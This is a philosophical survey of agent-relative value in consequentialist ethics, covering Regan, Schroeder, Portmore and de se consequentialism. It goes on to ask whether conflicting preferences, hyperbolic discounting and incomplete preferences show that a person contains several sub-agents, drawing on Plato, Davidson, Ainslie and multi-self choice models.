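Regan begins by defending Sen against the mistaken objection that his theory isn't universalisable. Moral requirements should be universalisable, which means, roughly, that they should be the same for everyone in the same circumstances. In Regan's examples, Jones is Tommy's father and Smith is John's. A theory can pass this test even if it requires Jones to help Tommy and Smith, faced with the same choice, to help John, because it requires each man to help his own child. A theory would fail if it required Jones to value wilderness and Smith to value energy-intensive industry, and nothing about the two men explained the difference. Sen avoids such arbitrary assignments by emphasising the evaluator's position.

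Regan accepts what Sen says about Everest but denies that it shows anything about morality. Observers to the south and east of the mountain receive different light, which explains how both their judgements can be right. Suppose Jones's son Tommy breaks his leg. Jones calls it terrible, and Smith says it isn't as bad as Jones makes out. Nothing here corresponds to the two patterns of light, since there is one broken leg, which Jones thinks of as his son's and Smith thinks of as someone else's son's. We can also separate how Everest looks from whether that look is beautiful, but how the broken leg "looks" from Jones's moral position is his moral judgement.

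Sen could reply that Jones and Smith are evaluating different things, because Jones is thinking of how the accident affects his own relationship with Tommy. But then Jones would have to love the boy only as "my son" and not as Tommy, which Regan finds unacceptable. Regan can come closest to understanding Sen by supposing that Jones ought to care more about the leg than Smith does. He sets this aside as a different idea, though later defenders of relative value have made it central.

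Regan's main argument would stand even if the analogy worked. Consequentialists want the goodness of outcomes to explain why acts are right. Regan considers three possible meanings of "good from Jones's point of view" and argues that none of these kinds of goodness explains why an act is right.

Perhaps it means that Jones, but not everyone, can correctly call the outcome good, full stop. Then if Smith helps John, Jones has to say that Smith acted rightly but produced a worse outcome than he could have. Jones can explain this only by saying that the outcome was best from Smith's point of view. But he must think that Smith's evaluation is wrong, so he can't use it to explain why the act was right. Nor can he switch to Smith's point of view whenever he judges what Smith brings about, because the two men might bring about one outcome together, and Jones would then have to give it two incompatible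 values.

To avoid this, we could say that Jones's point of view applies to outcomes only when we consider them as consequences of Jones's acts. But then "good from Jones's point of view" just means "what Jones is supposed to bring about", so an outcome's being good from his point of view doesn't explain why he should bring it about.

The remaining reading, which Regan thinks Sen intended, follows the Everest example. Judgements of value now have a use beyond choosing and judging acts, but they are always relative, so even Jones can never call an outcome simply good. When he says that the broken leg is terrible, he means that it is terrible from the point of view of Tommy's father. He can add with equal truth that it isn't so bad from the point of view of someone who isn't. Jones is the father, but nothing in the evaluations themselves favours either position, so he still needs a reason to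 act on the father's ranking. If his reason is that everyone is supposed to act on his own ranking, then this rule, and not the goodness of the outcome alone, explains why his act is right. The problem arises because Jones can't act without favouring one point of view, whereas someone who admires Everest from the south needn't think it better for the mountain to be beautiful from there than from the east.

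Regan admits that his argument against this last reading is weaker than the other two and might seem to beg the question. He replies that goodness explains more in a neutral theory, because the question of which point of view to act on never arises there. This difference is real but small, because a neutral theory also needs a principle connecting goodness to action, namely that everyone should bring about the best outcome, and the goodness of outcomes doesn't supply that principle either.

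### Moore's argument against egoism

Regan uses the same reasoning to rescue part of G. E. Moore's argument, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), that egoists contradict themselves. We can think of egoism as an evaluator-relative theory, since it gives each person his own good to pursue. Moore couldn't make sense of something being good for a person without being simply good. He reasoned that if I should pursue only my own happiness, my happiness must be the only good thing, and that if you should pursue only yours, the same must be true of your happiness. These conclusions can't both be true.

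The philosopher Bernard Williams denied that egoists must contradict themselves, and Regan agrees. An egoist can tell different people to pursue different things without calling any of those things the only good. But Moore was a consequentialist, and people often present egoism as a consequentialist theory. Regan thinks Moore should have said that egoists can't present their theory this way without contradicting themselves. If my happiness is simply good and yours isn't, I can't explain why you are right to pursue yours. If each is good only from its owner's point of view, there is no contradiction, but goodness no longer explains why each of us should pursue his own. So egoism can be a consistent set of instructions, but an egoist can't claim that acts are right because their consequences are good.

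### Bad advice and self-defeat

Regan also thinks relative theories would have bad results in practice. Suppose Jones can help either boy and asks Smith which to help. The theory requires Jones to help Tommy, but it requires Smith to advise him to help John, since that advice has the best consequences by Smith's ranking. A neutral theory can also require insincere advice, for example to someone who always does the opposite of what you recommend. But you would still be trying to get him to do the right thing, whereas Smith is trying to get Jones to do the wrong thing.

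Relative theories can also defeat their own aims. To put numbers on Regan's example, suppose each father can give a benefit of 2 to his own son or 3 to the other man's son, and must count his own son's welfare double. Whatever Smith does, Jones ranks the outcome higher if he helps his own son, Tommy, because 2 × 2 is more than 3. Smith reasons the same way about his son, John, so each boy gets 2. If each father had helped the other's son, each boy would have got 3, and both fathers would have ranked that outcome higher.

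Defenders can change the rankings to avoid these results. Hammerton suggests that manipulating another parent into acting wrongly could be worse relative to you than your own child going without help, and he thinks Sen answered Regan in roughly this way in 1983. He also suggests, adapting an idea of Derek Parfit's, that everyone's ranking could put cooperation first in cases like that of the two fathers, though he admits that this seems a little ad hoc. Adjusting the rankings also gives some support to Regan's main complaint, because if we adjust them until they recommend the acts we already think right, they can't be our reason for thinking those acts right.

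### Good relative to, and orange relative to

The philosopher Douglas Portmore argued in 2005 that relative rankings let us keep constraints and also keep what makes consequentialism attractive. He called the attractive part the "compelling idea" that it is always permissible to bring about the best available outcome. He proposed that "good" works like "I", in that what it refers to depends on who is speaking. Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, shows that the compelling idea is false on this proposal.

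If Portmore is right about "good", then Franz, Hans and Jens can each truly say, "It is worse for me to commit a murder than for both of the others to," and "It is always permissible for me to bring about the most good." But the compelling idea is about everyone, so it must also be true when Franz applies it to Hans. If Hans could prevent the other two murders by committing one, Franz would agree that Hans must not do it. In Franz's row of the table, however, a murder by Hans has a badness of 1, while murders by Franz and Jens have a total badness of 4. So when Franz speaks of the best outcome, he means the one in which Hans commits murder, and he has to say that Hans may not bring it about. Everyone else has to say the same about somebody, so the compelling idea is false whoever states it. Schroeder compares "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone says it, although it doesn't follow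 that everyone is here now.

Defenders of relative value could stop making claims about the ordinary word "good" and treat "good relative to" as a technical term, like "electron". We believe in electrons because of what they explain, and we could believe in relative value for the same reason. Schroeder replies that if a term gets its meaning entirely from a theory, replacing it with another word doesn't change the theory. So if "good relative to" and "orange relative to" mean nothing outside the theory, the theory that each person ought to bring about the most of what is good relative to her is the same as the theory that she ought to bring about the most of what is orange relative to her. The orange version isn't deeply attractive, so if the "good" version is, we must already have some grasp of what "good relative to" means.

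Schroeder doubts that we do. The phrase doesn't mean "good for", as the previous section explained. "Good from Franz's point of view" might mean that things seem good to Franz. But a murder by Franz isn't really worse than two other murders put together, so his point of view would then be mistaken, and constraints would exist only because everyone is mistaken in the same way. Schroeder also doesn't think that philosophers have an uncontroversial distinction between relative and neutral value. Thomas Nagel, who usually gets credit for one, distinguished between reasons that everyone has and reasons that only some people have. He then assumed that every reason is a reason to promote some outcome, and posited relative values to match the relative reasons.

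Schroeder also complains that the relative theory is needlessly complicated. Deontologists, who believe in constraints but don't derive them from the value of outcomes, need one list of forbidden acts, whereas the relative theory needs a list for each person and an explanation of why the lists are so similar. This seems weak, because one rule about centred outcomes can replace all the lists. In the example of Franz, Hans and Jens, the rule is that a murder by the marked person is three times as bad as a murder by anyone else. But the orange theory could have a rule of the same form, so Schroeder's main challenge remains.

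### What each person ought to prefer

One answer to the challenge is that people do sometimes talk about relative value. Hammerton imagines a parent who rescues two children she doesn't know from a flood and leaves her own child to drown. Someone might say that, from her position as a parent, her child's drowning was worse than the drowning of two strangers. Since the speaker is blaming her, he doesn't mean only that it was worse for her.

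Portmore, like Thomas Hurka and Michael Smith, gives a more systematic answer. It develops the thought that Regan set aside, that Jones ought to care more than other people about Tommy's leg. On this analysis, A is better than B relative to Franz if and only if it is fitting for Franz to prefer A to B. A is better than B, full stop, if and only if it is fitting for everyone to prefer A to B. We can then understand both relative and neutral value through fitting preference, an idea we already have. Cullity's account in the previous section is of the same kind.

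Schroeder objects that these two definitions don't leave room for constraints. The constraint on Franz seemed puzzling because one murder is neutrally better than two. By the definition of neutral value, it is fitting for everyone to prefer that Franz commit the murder. "Everyone" includes Franz, so by the definition of relative value, his committing it is also better relative to him. But the constraint was supposed to hold because his committing it is worse relative to him.

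Hammerton reports that Jussi Suikkanen answered in 2009 by defining neutral value in terms of an impartial spectator, as Cullity later did. Franz isn't the spectator, so it can be fitting for him to prefer not to commit murder, even though it is fitting for the spectator to prefer one murder to two.

Michael Smith instead distinguishes the features that make an outcome good. If a child narrowly escapes a falling tree, anyone can be glad that someone has escaped injury. If she is my daughter, I can also be glad that my child has escaped, and this feature refers to me. Similarly, for Franz, the fact that he himself would be a murderer could outweigh the fact that there would be fewer murders. Either reply alone removes the inconsistency.

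But neither shows that Franz ought to have the preference the theory needs, and Emet argues that he ought not. Emet assumes only that the worse an outcome is, the more disfavour it deserves. If Franz must not commit a murder even to prevent fifty murders by other people, then the murder he would commit must deserve vastly more disfavour from him than those murders do. Emet finds this self-centred. Suppose you have deliberately injured someone, who will die unless you treat him, and someone else has done the same to two other people. You can save either your victim or the other two. You may have a duty to your victim, but it is strange to think his death deserves more disfavour from you than both of the other deaths, just because you would be his murderer.

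Emet adds that we don't think of good deeds in this way. If you insisted on helping a stranger yourself when someone else would have helped him slightly more, you would seem to want the glory. Emet thinks the most plausible defences of constraints are about the victim, for example that a person's dignity rules out using him merely as a means. These defences include no claim about whose wrongdoing deserves more disfavour.

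Emet does accept that the suffering of a parent's own child deserves more disfavour from that parent than the suffering of a distant child. This seems right, and it means the analysis supports relative value within families better than it supports relative value as an explanation of constraints.

Schroeder raises a related problem. Suppose A is better than B, and Franz can stop Hans and Jens from wrongly preferring B only by wrongly preferring B himself. It still isn't fitting for him to prefer B. This is a constraint on preferences, and defenders of the analysis don't introduce relative value to explain it, so they need to explain why constraints on acts are different.

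### Neutral value with private outcomes

*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* introduces a theory on which Franz, Hans and Jens share a single ranking but choose from different outcomes. It uses the example of two people in a restaurant, one of whom orders soup and the other a sandwich. They could still agree about what is good to order if the waiter gave one of them a menu of soups and the other a menu of sandwiches.

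The theory starts from subjective consequentialism, which evaluates an act by the outcomes the agent expects. Lois Lane has enough battery for one phone call to save the world, and she doesn't know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. She gives Superman's arrival a utility of 10 and Clark's 1, and she is 99 per cent confident that the man she calls will come and 1 per cent confident that the other will. Calling Superman's number has an expected utility of 9.9 + 0.01 = 9.91, and calling Clark's has 0.99 + 0.1 = 1.09. She should therefore call Superman's number, even though the same man would turn up in either case. His arrival as Superman and his arrival as Clark are a single event, but they count as two outcomes because she thinks of them differently.

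In the same way, if Franz thinks "I kill", this is a different outcome from "Franz kills", which is how everyone else thinks of the event. Philosophers call thoughts about oneself as oneself *de se*, and the theory's name is de se consequentialism. Since only Franz can think of a killing by Franz as "I kill", that outcome is private, and it can't be among anyone else's options. If we call it I_F, Franz chooses between I_F and H&J. Hans chooses between I_H and J&F, and Jens between I_J and H&F. One neutral ranking now forbids all three men to kill:

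H = J = F > H&J = H&F = J&F > I_F = I_H = I_J.

The left-hand part of the ranking represents what a bystander would think, that one killing is better than two. The earlier contradiction depended on treating J, which is better than J&F, as the outcome Jens must avoid. Now the outcome he must avoid is I_J, at the bottom of the ranking, so the ranking is not circular.

Campbell Brown had argued that replacing plain outcomes with centred ones isn't enough, because some centred outcomes will still be the worst and other people may have to kill to prevent them. De se consequentialism avoids this because Hans can't have "I, Franz, kill" as one of his outcomes. It also suggests an answer to Regan's question of why Jones should act on his own point of view. Franz evaluates his own outcomes because they are the only ones he can choose from.

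The theory requires the value of an outcome to depend on how someone thinks of it. An obvious objection is that when Franz thinks "I kill" and "Franz kills", both thoughts represent the same event, so they can't differ in value. The paper's reply is that value belongs to the outcome as the agent represents it, not to the event. Two paintings of the same landscape can likewise differ in beauty. A policy-maker, who sees every killing from the outside, couldn't see the special badness of my own killing, but according to the paper this is true of any theory with constraints. If someone will kill whatever you do, "It is always wrong that anyone kills" gives you no guidance, but "It is always wrong to kill" does, because it means that you yourself must not kill.

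This seems a fair reply to people who already accept constraints, but the Lois example does little to support the ranking. Like the earlier mirror example, it depends on a mistake about who is who, and Franz knows that he is Franz. The paper works out what the constraint implies if value is neutral and treats the result as a discovery about value, without trying to show independently that his killing is worse when he thinks of it as his own. Emet's worry about self-centredness therefore applies here too.

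### Which premise to give up

Five claims together produce the contradiction, so everyone has to reject at least one of them:

- None of the three men may commit a murder, even to prevent the other two from doing so.
- It is always permissible to bring about the best outcome.
- One ranking of outcomes is correct for everyone.
- The three men's options come from a common set of outcomes.
- It is better for one of the men to murder than for him and another to do so, whatever his reason.

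Traditional consequentialists give up the constraint, as must anyone who accepts Regan's defence of neutral value and wants to remain a traditional consequentialist. De se consequentialists give up the common set of outcomes. Anyone who adopts the neutral ranking that Cullity considers, on which a murder to prevent two others is more than twice as bad as an ordinary one, gives up the claim that the murderer's reason makes no difference to how bad the murder is.

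Schroeder advises people who believe in constraints to be deontologists, which means giving up the claim that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. Regan credits Parfit with an observation that makes this easier to accept. Most parents who favour their own child would admit that the same benefit to a neighbour's child is just as good, and they don't think they need a special ranking to justify favouring their own.

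Sen gives up the single ranking of outcomes, and Portmore follows him to keep both the constraint and the permission to do what is best. Schroeder thinks Portmore loses the permission along with the single ranking. He argues that people found it compelling that there is one ranking of outcomes, from better to worse, and that nobody ever does wrong by bringing about the top-ranked outcome.

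## When conflicting values count as separate sub-agents

If two evaluators can correctly rank the same outcomes differently, it is tempting to reason backwards, from two opposed rankings to two evaluators. One person often seems to have opposed rankings. A woman looking at a slice of cake may want to eat it and also, for the sake of her health, want to leave it. The inference has four steps:

1. An evaluator has one utility function.
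2. Two functions that rank outcomes in opposite ways can't both belong to one evaluator.
3. A person contains two such functions.
4. So a person contains two evaluators.

If the argument works, we can find a person's sub-agents by counting her rankings. Plato gave a version of the argument more than two thousand years before the first utility function.

### The thirsty man who won't drink

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether we learn with one part of ourselves, get angry with another and want food and drink with a third, or do each of these with the whole soul. He answers that the same thing can't do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing, so if we find such opposites in the soul, it must have more than one part.

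Socrates deals with two apparent exceptions. A man who stands still while moving his hands and head seems to be at rest and in motion at once, but part of him is at rest and another part is moving. A spinning top also seems to do both. Socrates says it is at rest with respect to its axis, as long as it doesn't tilt, and in motion with respect to its circumference.

Wanting something and rejecting it are opposites, like pulling and pushing. Yet some thirsty people refuse to drink. Socrates concludes that something in them urges them to drink and something else forbids it and overrules the urge. The urge comes from appetite and the prohibition from reasoning. He compares such a person to an archer who pushes the bow away with one hand and draws it back with the other.

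Socrates uses a story about a man named Leontius to argue for a third part of the soul. Leontius noticed some corpses at the place of execution and felt both a desire to look and disgust. He covered his head for a while, then ran up to the bodies with his eyes wide open and told his eyes to take their fill. His anger opposed his desire, so the anger can't have belonged to appetite. Socrates thinks it doesn't belong to reason either, because small children are full of anger long before they can reason.

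Socrates insists that thirst is a desire for drink, not for good drink. His argument needs this restriction because if the man's thirst were for good drink, he could refuse a harmful drink without opposing his thirst. The restriction also keeps the argument from dividing the soul into too many parts. Someone who is tired and thirsty may want both to stay in bed and to fetch water. But her thirst is just for drink and her tiredness just for rest, and these desires conflict only because the water is in the kitchen.

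But if thirst takes no account of whether the drink is good, it isn't a ranking of fully described outcomes. It responds to one feature of them, and the man's reasoning responds to another. He favours the drink because it would relieve his thirst and opposes it because it would harm him. These look like different respects, and Plato's principle allows one thing to have opposites in different respects. The argument is more convincing if it is about impulses, since the man feels a pull towards the water while something holds him back. It then supports two sources of motivation, but not two complete rankings.

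Having two sources of motivation doesn't settle whether there are two agents. Some scholars think Plato's principle leaves us with three subjects and no single person, because Socrates says of the man moving his hands that one thing in him moves and another stands still. Brown disagrees in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic*, arguing that the parts belong to one agent. When Socrates comes to the thirsty man, he restates the principle and says that a thing can't do opposites "by the same thing of itself". One man can therefore move by one part of himself and stand still by another. Brown adds that Plato needs a single agent to hold responsible. If the reasoning part alone were responsible for what we do, we would be blaming an innocent bystander, or even a victim, whenever appetite won.

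### What an evaluator can have only one of

The premise that an evaluator has one utility function is false as stated. Ann's preferences fit many functions that differ only in scale, and rescaling her utilities does not create a second evaluator. The premise should be that an evaluator has one ranking of outcomes and of lotteries over them. This is enough for the next step of the argument, because a function that ranks Cardiff above Bangkok still does so after a change of scale.

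A worse problem is that the repaired premise can be either a definition or a claim about people. If we define an evaluator as whatever has exactly one ranking, the premise is true, but the conclusion that a person contains two evaluators only means that she has two rankings. We learn nothing about whether the rankings belong to parts that think or act.

Suppose instead that an evaluator is something more substantial, such as a person or a part of a person with its own beliefs. Then the premise may be false, since a person could be one evaluator with disorderly preferences. Many people's choices in Allais's example fit no utility function. The usual conclusion is that their preferences violate the independence axiom, not that each person contains two evaluators.

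### Wanting the cake and wanting to be healthy

The premise that a person contains two opposed functions also needs more support than the cake example provides. Suppose the woman can have cake or fruit and scores each from 0 to 10 for pleasure and for health. Her utility function weights health at 0.7 and pleasure at 0.3.

| | Pleasure | Health | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 10 | 2 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 |
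| Fruit | 4 | 9 | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5 |

Cake ranks first in the pleasure column and fruit ranks first in the health column. Each column records one attribute that the woman cares about, and her own ranking of the options combines them. Neither column is an evaluator's utility function, so the conflict between them doesn't show that there are two evaluators. Similarly, a person buying a house wants it to be large and cheap, but we don't suppose that she contains one buyer who cares only about size and another who cares only about price.

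A single function can explain why she feels torn, because she loses something she wants whichever she chooses. It also predicts that she would choose an equally delicious cake over the fruit if the cake had a health score of 7, since its utility would be 7.9. Someone else with the same tastes might give pleasure a weight of 0.7 and health 0.3. The original cake would then score 7.6 and the fruit 5.5, so the two people would disagree about what to eat even though the same attributes attract them both.

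The weights don't prove that there is only one evaluator, because two sub-agents who always compromised at the same rate would produce the same choices. But they do remove our reason for believing in two, since it is normal for a single evaluator who cares about more than one attribute to want incompatible things.

Some people doubt that we can always find such weights. Edmonds, in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, imagines an agent who wants both income and love and has no meaningful way to convert one into the other. He argues that inferring a conversion rate from the agent's choices is circular if the utility function is supposed to explain those choices, unless the rate inferred in one situation also predicts what the agent does in others.

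Edmonds's main example is chess. Early in a game, players can't calculate which moves will win, so they judge positions by factors such as the number of pieces, how far the pawns have advanced and how much time is left. A player's trade-offs between these factors vary with the position and the opponent, and may vary even between two matches that reach the same position against the same opponent. Edmonds concludes that the trade-off results from making the decision rather than motivating it beforehand.

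The chess example is weaker than the one about income and love. Pieces and pawns matter to the player as signs of who will win, and we would expect a sensible player to weigh those signs differently in different positions, because her beliefs about how to win change even though her goal doesn't. Love, by contrast, isn't a sign of income, or of some third thing the agent really wants. But even if nothing converts one into the other, it doesn't follow that one sub-agent wants money and another wants love. Edmonds describes a single agent with several utilities. Someone who accepts his view should reject the premise that an evaluator has one utility function, and without that premise the argument for two evaluators fails.

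### A cause that is not a reason

Donald Davidson argued for dividing the mind on other grounds in his 1982 essay "Paradoxes of Irrationality", which appears in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He takes his main example from Freud. A man trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that it won't endanger anyone else. On his way home, he realises it may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off the tram, goes back and returns it to the path.

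The man has a reason for everything he does here except tripping. According to Davidson, a reason consists of a desire and a belief, which explain an action in two ways. The content of the man's desire and belief shows why going back seemed worth doing, and having that desire and belief causes him to go.

Now suppose the man judges that, all things considered, the danger isn't worth the time and trouble of going back, but he goes back anyway. Socrates denied that anyone acts like this, because he thought people do what is worse only through ignorance. Davidson calls this denial the Plato Principle. He contrasts it with the Medea Principle, on which an alien force overwhelms the person's will, as when Medea begs her own hand not to kill her children. If the Medea Principle applied to the man in the park, he wouldn't return the branch intentionally. Davidson thinks he does return it intentionally,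 while knowing that he judges it the worse option.

Davidson doesn't think that competing desires divide a mind. We often have good reasons both for and against doing something, and we decide best when we consider them all. To judge that going back isn't worth the trouble, the man must already have compared the danger with the inconvenience, so both considerations must be in the same part of his mind. This agrees with the weighted function for cake and fruit.

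The man's action needs explaining because he also accepts the principle that he ought to do what he judges best all things considered. He weighed his desire to move the branch against other considerations and found it too weak, but the desire then made him ignore his principle. It gave him a motive for ignoring the principle, but no reason to think the principle wrong. Wishful thinking has the same structure. If a young man believes he has shapely calves only because he would like to have them, his wish causes the belief without giving him any evidence for it.

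In both cases, one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. This is not odd when the states are in different minds. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, my wish causes you to want a closer look. But it isn't your reason for coming in, and you may not know about it. Davidson proposes that something similar can happen within one person if the mind has partly independent divisions. In the branch case, one division contains the man's judgement that he should go home, and another contains his intention to go back, each with its own supporting beliefs and desires.

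These divisions are not obviously sub-agents. Davidson says that we needn't imagine "a little agent" in each of them, and that they can overlap, so that one belief may belong to several. He also thinks there is a limit to how far we can divide a mind, because we can identify a thought only by its connections with other thoughts. We couldn't say that someone thinks the ice is melting unless he had many true beliefs about ice, water and cold. It would therefore be hard to say that a part of the mind wanted cake if it had no other attitudes.

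The philosopher John Heil denies that we need to divide the mind at all. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, which defends Davidson, quotes Heil's example of someone who insults a student against his own better judgement. Heil says the desire to insult the student may just have more power to move the person than he thinks it deserves. Someone with an undivided mind can rank a desire low and still be strongly moved by it.

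Davidson accepts this explanation for someone who has no principle of acting on his best judgement. For someone who has the principle, he thinks the explanation leaves out the irrationality. If we describe the desire merely as a force, it might as well be a gust of wind, and a person isn't irrational for being blown over by the wind.

This reply seems too strong, because Heil can say that the desire has a content as well as a strength. The person knows what he wants and that he ranks it low, which is enough to make his action irrational. Davidson's own examples also raise a problem for his divisions. He says that humming a tune may help him remember a name, although the tune gives him no reason to believe that the name is correct. He doesn't consider this irrational, yet he says that a division ends wherever one mental state stops being a reason for what it causes. This would put a boundary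 between the tune and the name, and such boundaries are too common to mark out anything like an agent.

### Fifty dollars sooner or a hundred later

The cake is an easy case because the woman's ranking stays the same. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, studies people whose rankings reverse as time passes, even though they learn nothing new about the options. He attributes the reversals to how people discount delayed rewards, valuing them less the further away they are.

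Suppose a woman values a reward of *A* dollars that is *D* days away at *A*/(1 + *D*). (Ainslie's version also has a constant for the person's impatience, set to 1 here.) She can have $50 on day 10 or $100 on day 13. This table shows how she values each reward on different days.

| Compared on | $50 on day 10 | $100 on day 13 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/14 = 7.1 | $100 |
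| Day 5 | 50/6 = 8.3 | 100/9 = 11.1 | $100 |
| Day 8 | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 | neither |
| Day 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 | $50 |

Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which each day of delay removes the same proportion of a reward's value. Under this assumption, preferences never reverse as the rewards get closer. If each day removes 10 per cent, the $100 is worth $72.90 on day 10 and the $50 is worth $50. On day 0, both values are smaller by the same factor, so she prefers the $100 on both days.

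Experiments have found preference reversals in both people and pigeons. Many people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. If they kept these preferences, after three years they would want to switch from the $100 to the $50. The excitement of having money within reach can't explain this reversal, because the earliest payment was still a year away.

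The woman has a reason to interfere with her own later choice. On day 0, she can predict that she will take the $50 on day 10, and would pay up to about $2.60 in cash to make sure she gets the $100 instead. Pigeons will peck a key whose only effect is to prevent them from later choosing a small immediate amount of food over a larger delayed one. People buy tempting foods in small packages although large ones are cheaper, and students set themselves deadlines for their term papers.

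Someone who merely weighs pleasure against health has no motive to limit what he can choose later. In *Dangers of Willpower*, Ainslie says that conventional utility theory can explain why a person starts taking a drug, and why an experienced user might prefer it to sobriety without ambivalence, but not why an addict tries to restrict his own future choices. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1980 that people sometimes behave as if they had two selves, one who wants clean lungs and a long life and another who adores tobacco.

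Yet we can describe the woman with a single function, because her formula depends on the amount and the delay and is the same every day. "$100 three days from now" is a centred outcome, and she always gives it a value of 25. Her ranking reverses only if we describe the outcomes without "now", as getting $50 on day 10 and $100 on day 13. She therefore has one function over centred outcomes and a different function over plain outcomes each day, just as Jones and Smith can share the rule "my nephew gets the lesson" while wanting different boys to get it.

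Jones and Smith are still two men with a real conflict, so covering the woman's choices with one formula doesn't remove hers. But her conflict is between her preferences at different times, so she never needs to hold two opposed rankings at once. On day 10 she takes the $50 because she prefers it then, whereas Davidson's man acts against a judgement he holds while acting.

Ainslie's explanation fits this description. He treats the woman's motives at different times as successive interests that must bargain with one another. They all come from the same way of discounting, so he doesn't need a separate faculty of will or brain centres with incompatible goals. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly on any one occasion but both do better if they keep cooperating. Each day's interest favours taking the smaller reward that day and having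 the later interests wait.

A person can improve the outcome by treating her present choice as a sign of what she will do in future. Suppose the woman can choose every day between $50 at once and $100 three days later. If she considers today alone, the $50 is worth 50 to her and the $100 is worth 25. But suppose she believes she will repeat today's choice every day for the next thirty days. By her formula, thirty immediate payments of $50 now have a total value of about 200, and thirty delayed payments of $100 have a total of about 226. She should then wait, even though she still discounts each payment in the same way. The formula is equally consistent with seeing this as one person taking a longer view, which seems natural, and with Ainslie's description of it as a bargain between her successive interests.

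### Two systems in the brain

Another explanation of reversals is that a person has two parts that exist at the same time. The economist David Laibson proposed that people discount exponentially but also reduce the value of everything that isn't imminent by a fixed fraction. Suppose the woman has the same 10 per cent daily discount as before and a further reduction of one half. When the $50 is imminent, she values the $100 due on day 10 at 36.5, so she takes the $50. On day 0, neither reward is imminent, so the reduction applies to both and she prefers the $100. George Loewenstein suggested that the extra value of imminent rewards comes from aroused appetites and emotions.

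Brain imaging seemed to show these two parts. According to Ainslie, McClure and colleagues found in 2004 and 2007 that the valuation areas humans share with other animals respond only to imminent rewards, while prefrontal areas that are especially developed in humans respond to rewards at every delay.

Ainslie doubts that arousal can be the general explanation. People put off dull tasks without strong emotion. Some decisions they come to regret, such as buying a house against their better judgement, take longer than anyone stays aroused. Researchers have also had to count money and Amazon coupons as rewards that arouse appetite, which makes the idea hard to define.

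Even if the imaging results are right, they don't show that there are two evaluators. In the 2007 version of the model, each reward has one value that declines steeply with delay and another that declines slowly, and the person's overall value is a weighted average of the two. The arithmetic is the same as for the cake, with two brain systems in place of pleasure and health. A system that responds only to imminent rewards might supply one of the quantities that a single evaluator combines. Finding only one valuation system wouldn't show that a person's preferences were stable either, because the formula *A*/(1 + *D*) produces reversals without a second component. To count the evaluators, we would need to know what each system can do, such as whether it has its own information or can act without the other.

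### Counting agents by counting functions

The argument we began with assumes that we can tell evaluators apart by their utility functions. But suppose two sisters care only about their mother's recovery and rank all outcomes the same way. They share a utility function, yet one can sleep while the other drives to the hospital. They can even get in each other's way, as when one gives their mother her medicine without knowing that the other already has. They are two agents because they have separate beliefs and take separate actions, so agents can be distinct without having different utility functions.

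A difference in utility function doesn't seem to be sufficient for a different evaluator either. The woman with the two rewards preferred the $100 on both day 0 and day 5, but her utility functions on those days differed. Suppose we offer her a 70 per cent chance of the $100 on day 13 instead of the $50 for certain, and she values gambles at their expected value. On day 0, the gamble is worth 5.0 and the $50 is worth 4.5, so she takes the gamble. On day 5, the gamble is worth 7.8 and the $50 is worth 8.3, so she takes the $50. If every difference in function meant a different evaluator, she would become a new evaluator every day, well before her preference between the two rewards reverses on day 8.

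We could accept this and say that an evaluator is always a person at a moment. That is useful for some purposes, such as when a constraint requires a separate ranking for each person at each time. But it isn't what people mean when they say that part of them wants the cake. If we want fewer evaluators, we could ignore gambles and count only reversals between the two rewards. That would leave two evaluators, but the number would then depend on which comparisons we choose to include.

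We might hope that a person's choices would settle the number. Suppose a diner picks fish when the menu has only fish and steak, but picks steak when it also has salad. No single ranking of the three dishes fits, because fish has to be above steak for the first choice and below it for the second. Two selves with these utilities can produce both choices:

| | One self | The other self |
|---|---|---|
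| Fish | 3 | 4 |
| Steak | 1 | 5 |
| Salad | 1 | 0 |

Suppose each self's utilities are weighted by the gap between its best and worst dishes on the menu, so that a self with more at stake has more influence. On the short menu, the weights are 2 and 1. Fish gets 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 and steak gets 2 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 7. Adding salad raises the second weight to 5, because the second self hates salad. Fish now gets 26, steak gets 27 and salad gets 2, so the diner switches from fish to steak even though the only change was adding a dish the diner doesn't choose.

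We learn little about the diner from this explanation if we could have explained any other choice in the same way. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) prove that theories of this kind typically have no testable implications unless they limit the number of selves, even if they specify exactly how the selves' preferences combine into a decision. The range of behaviour that such a theory can fit grows in proportion to the number of selves it allows, and with enough selves it fits whatever the person does.

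An earlier version of the paper, Ambrus and Rozen's *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), measures how irrational a pattern of choices is by counting "mistakes". Under an additional technical assumption, five utility functions are generally enough to account for each mistake. So a theorist who kept adding selves, each with its own utility function, could eventually explain all of a person's inconsistencies.

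Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves. Researchers can count the members of a family or a committee, but for one person they need another kind of evidence, or a theory that rules out some patterns of choice. Ainslie's formula rules out some patterns because, once we know how steeply the woman discounts, it implies that her preference will change on day 8 and not change back before day 10. A theorist who could add selves freely could have fitted any date.

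## Incomplete preferences as committees of sub-agents

Some theorists start from pairs of options that a person doesn't rank at all, rather than from her opposed rankings, which are a poor way to count her sub-agents. A person with such gaps in her preferences can behave like a committee whose members must all agree to any change.

### An unranked pair that is not a tie

A woman choosing a painting for her hall has no preference between a landscape and a portrait. The dealer offers to clean the landscape for free. She would rather have it cleaned than not, but she still has no preference between the cleaned landscape and the portrait. This means she didn't like the two paintings equally to begin with, because if she had, she would now prefer the cleaned landscape to the portrait.

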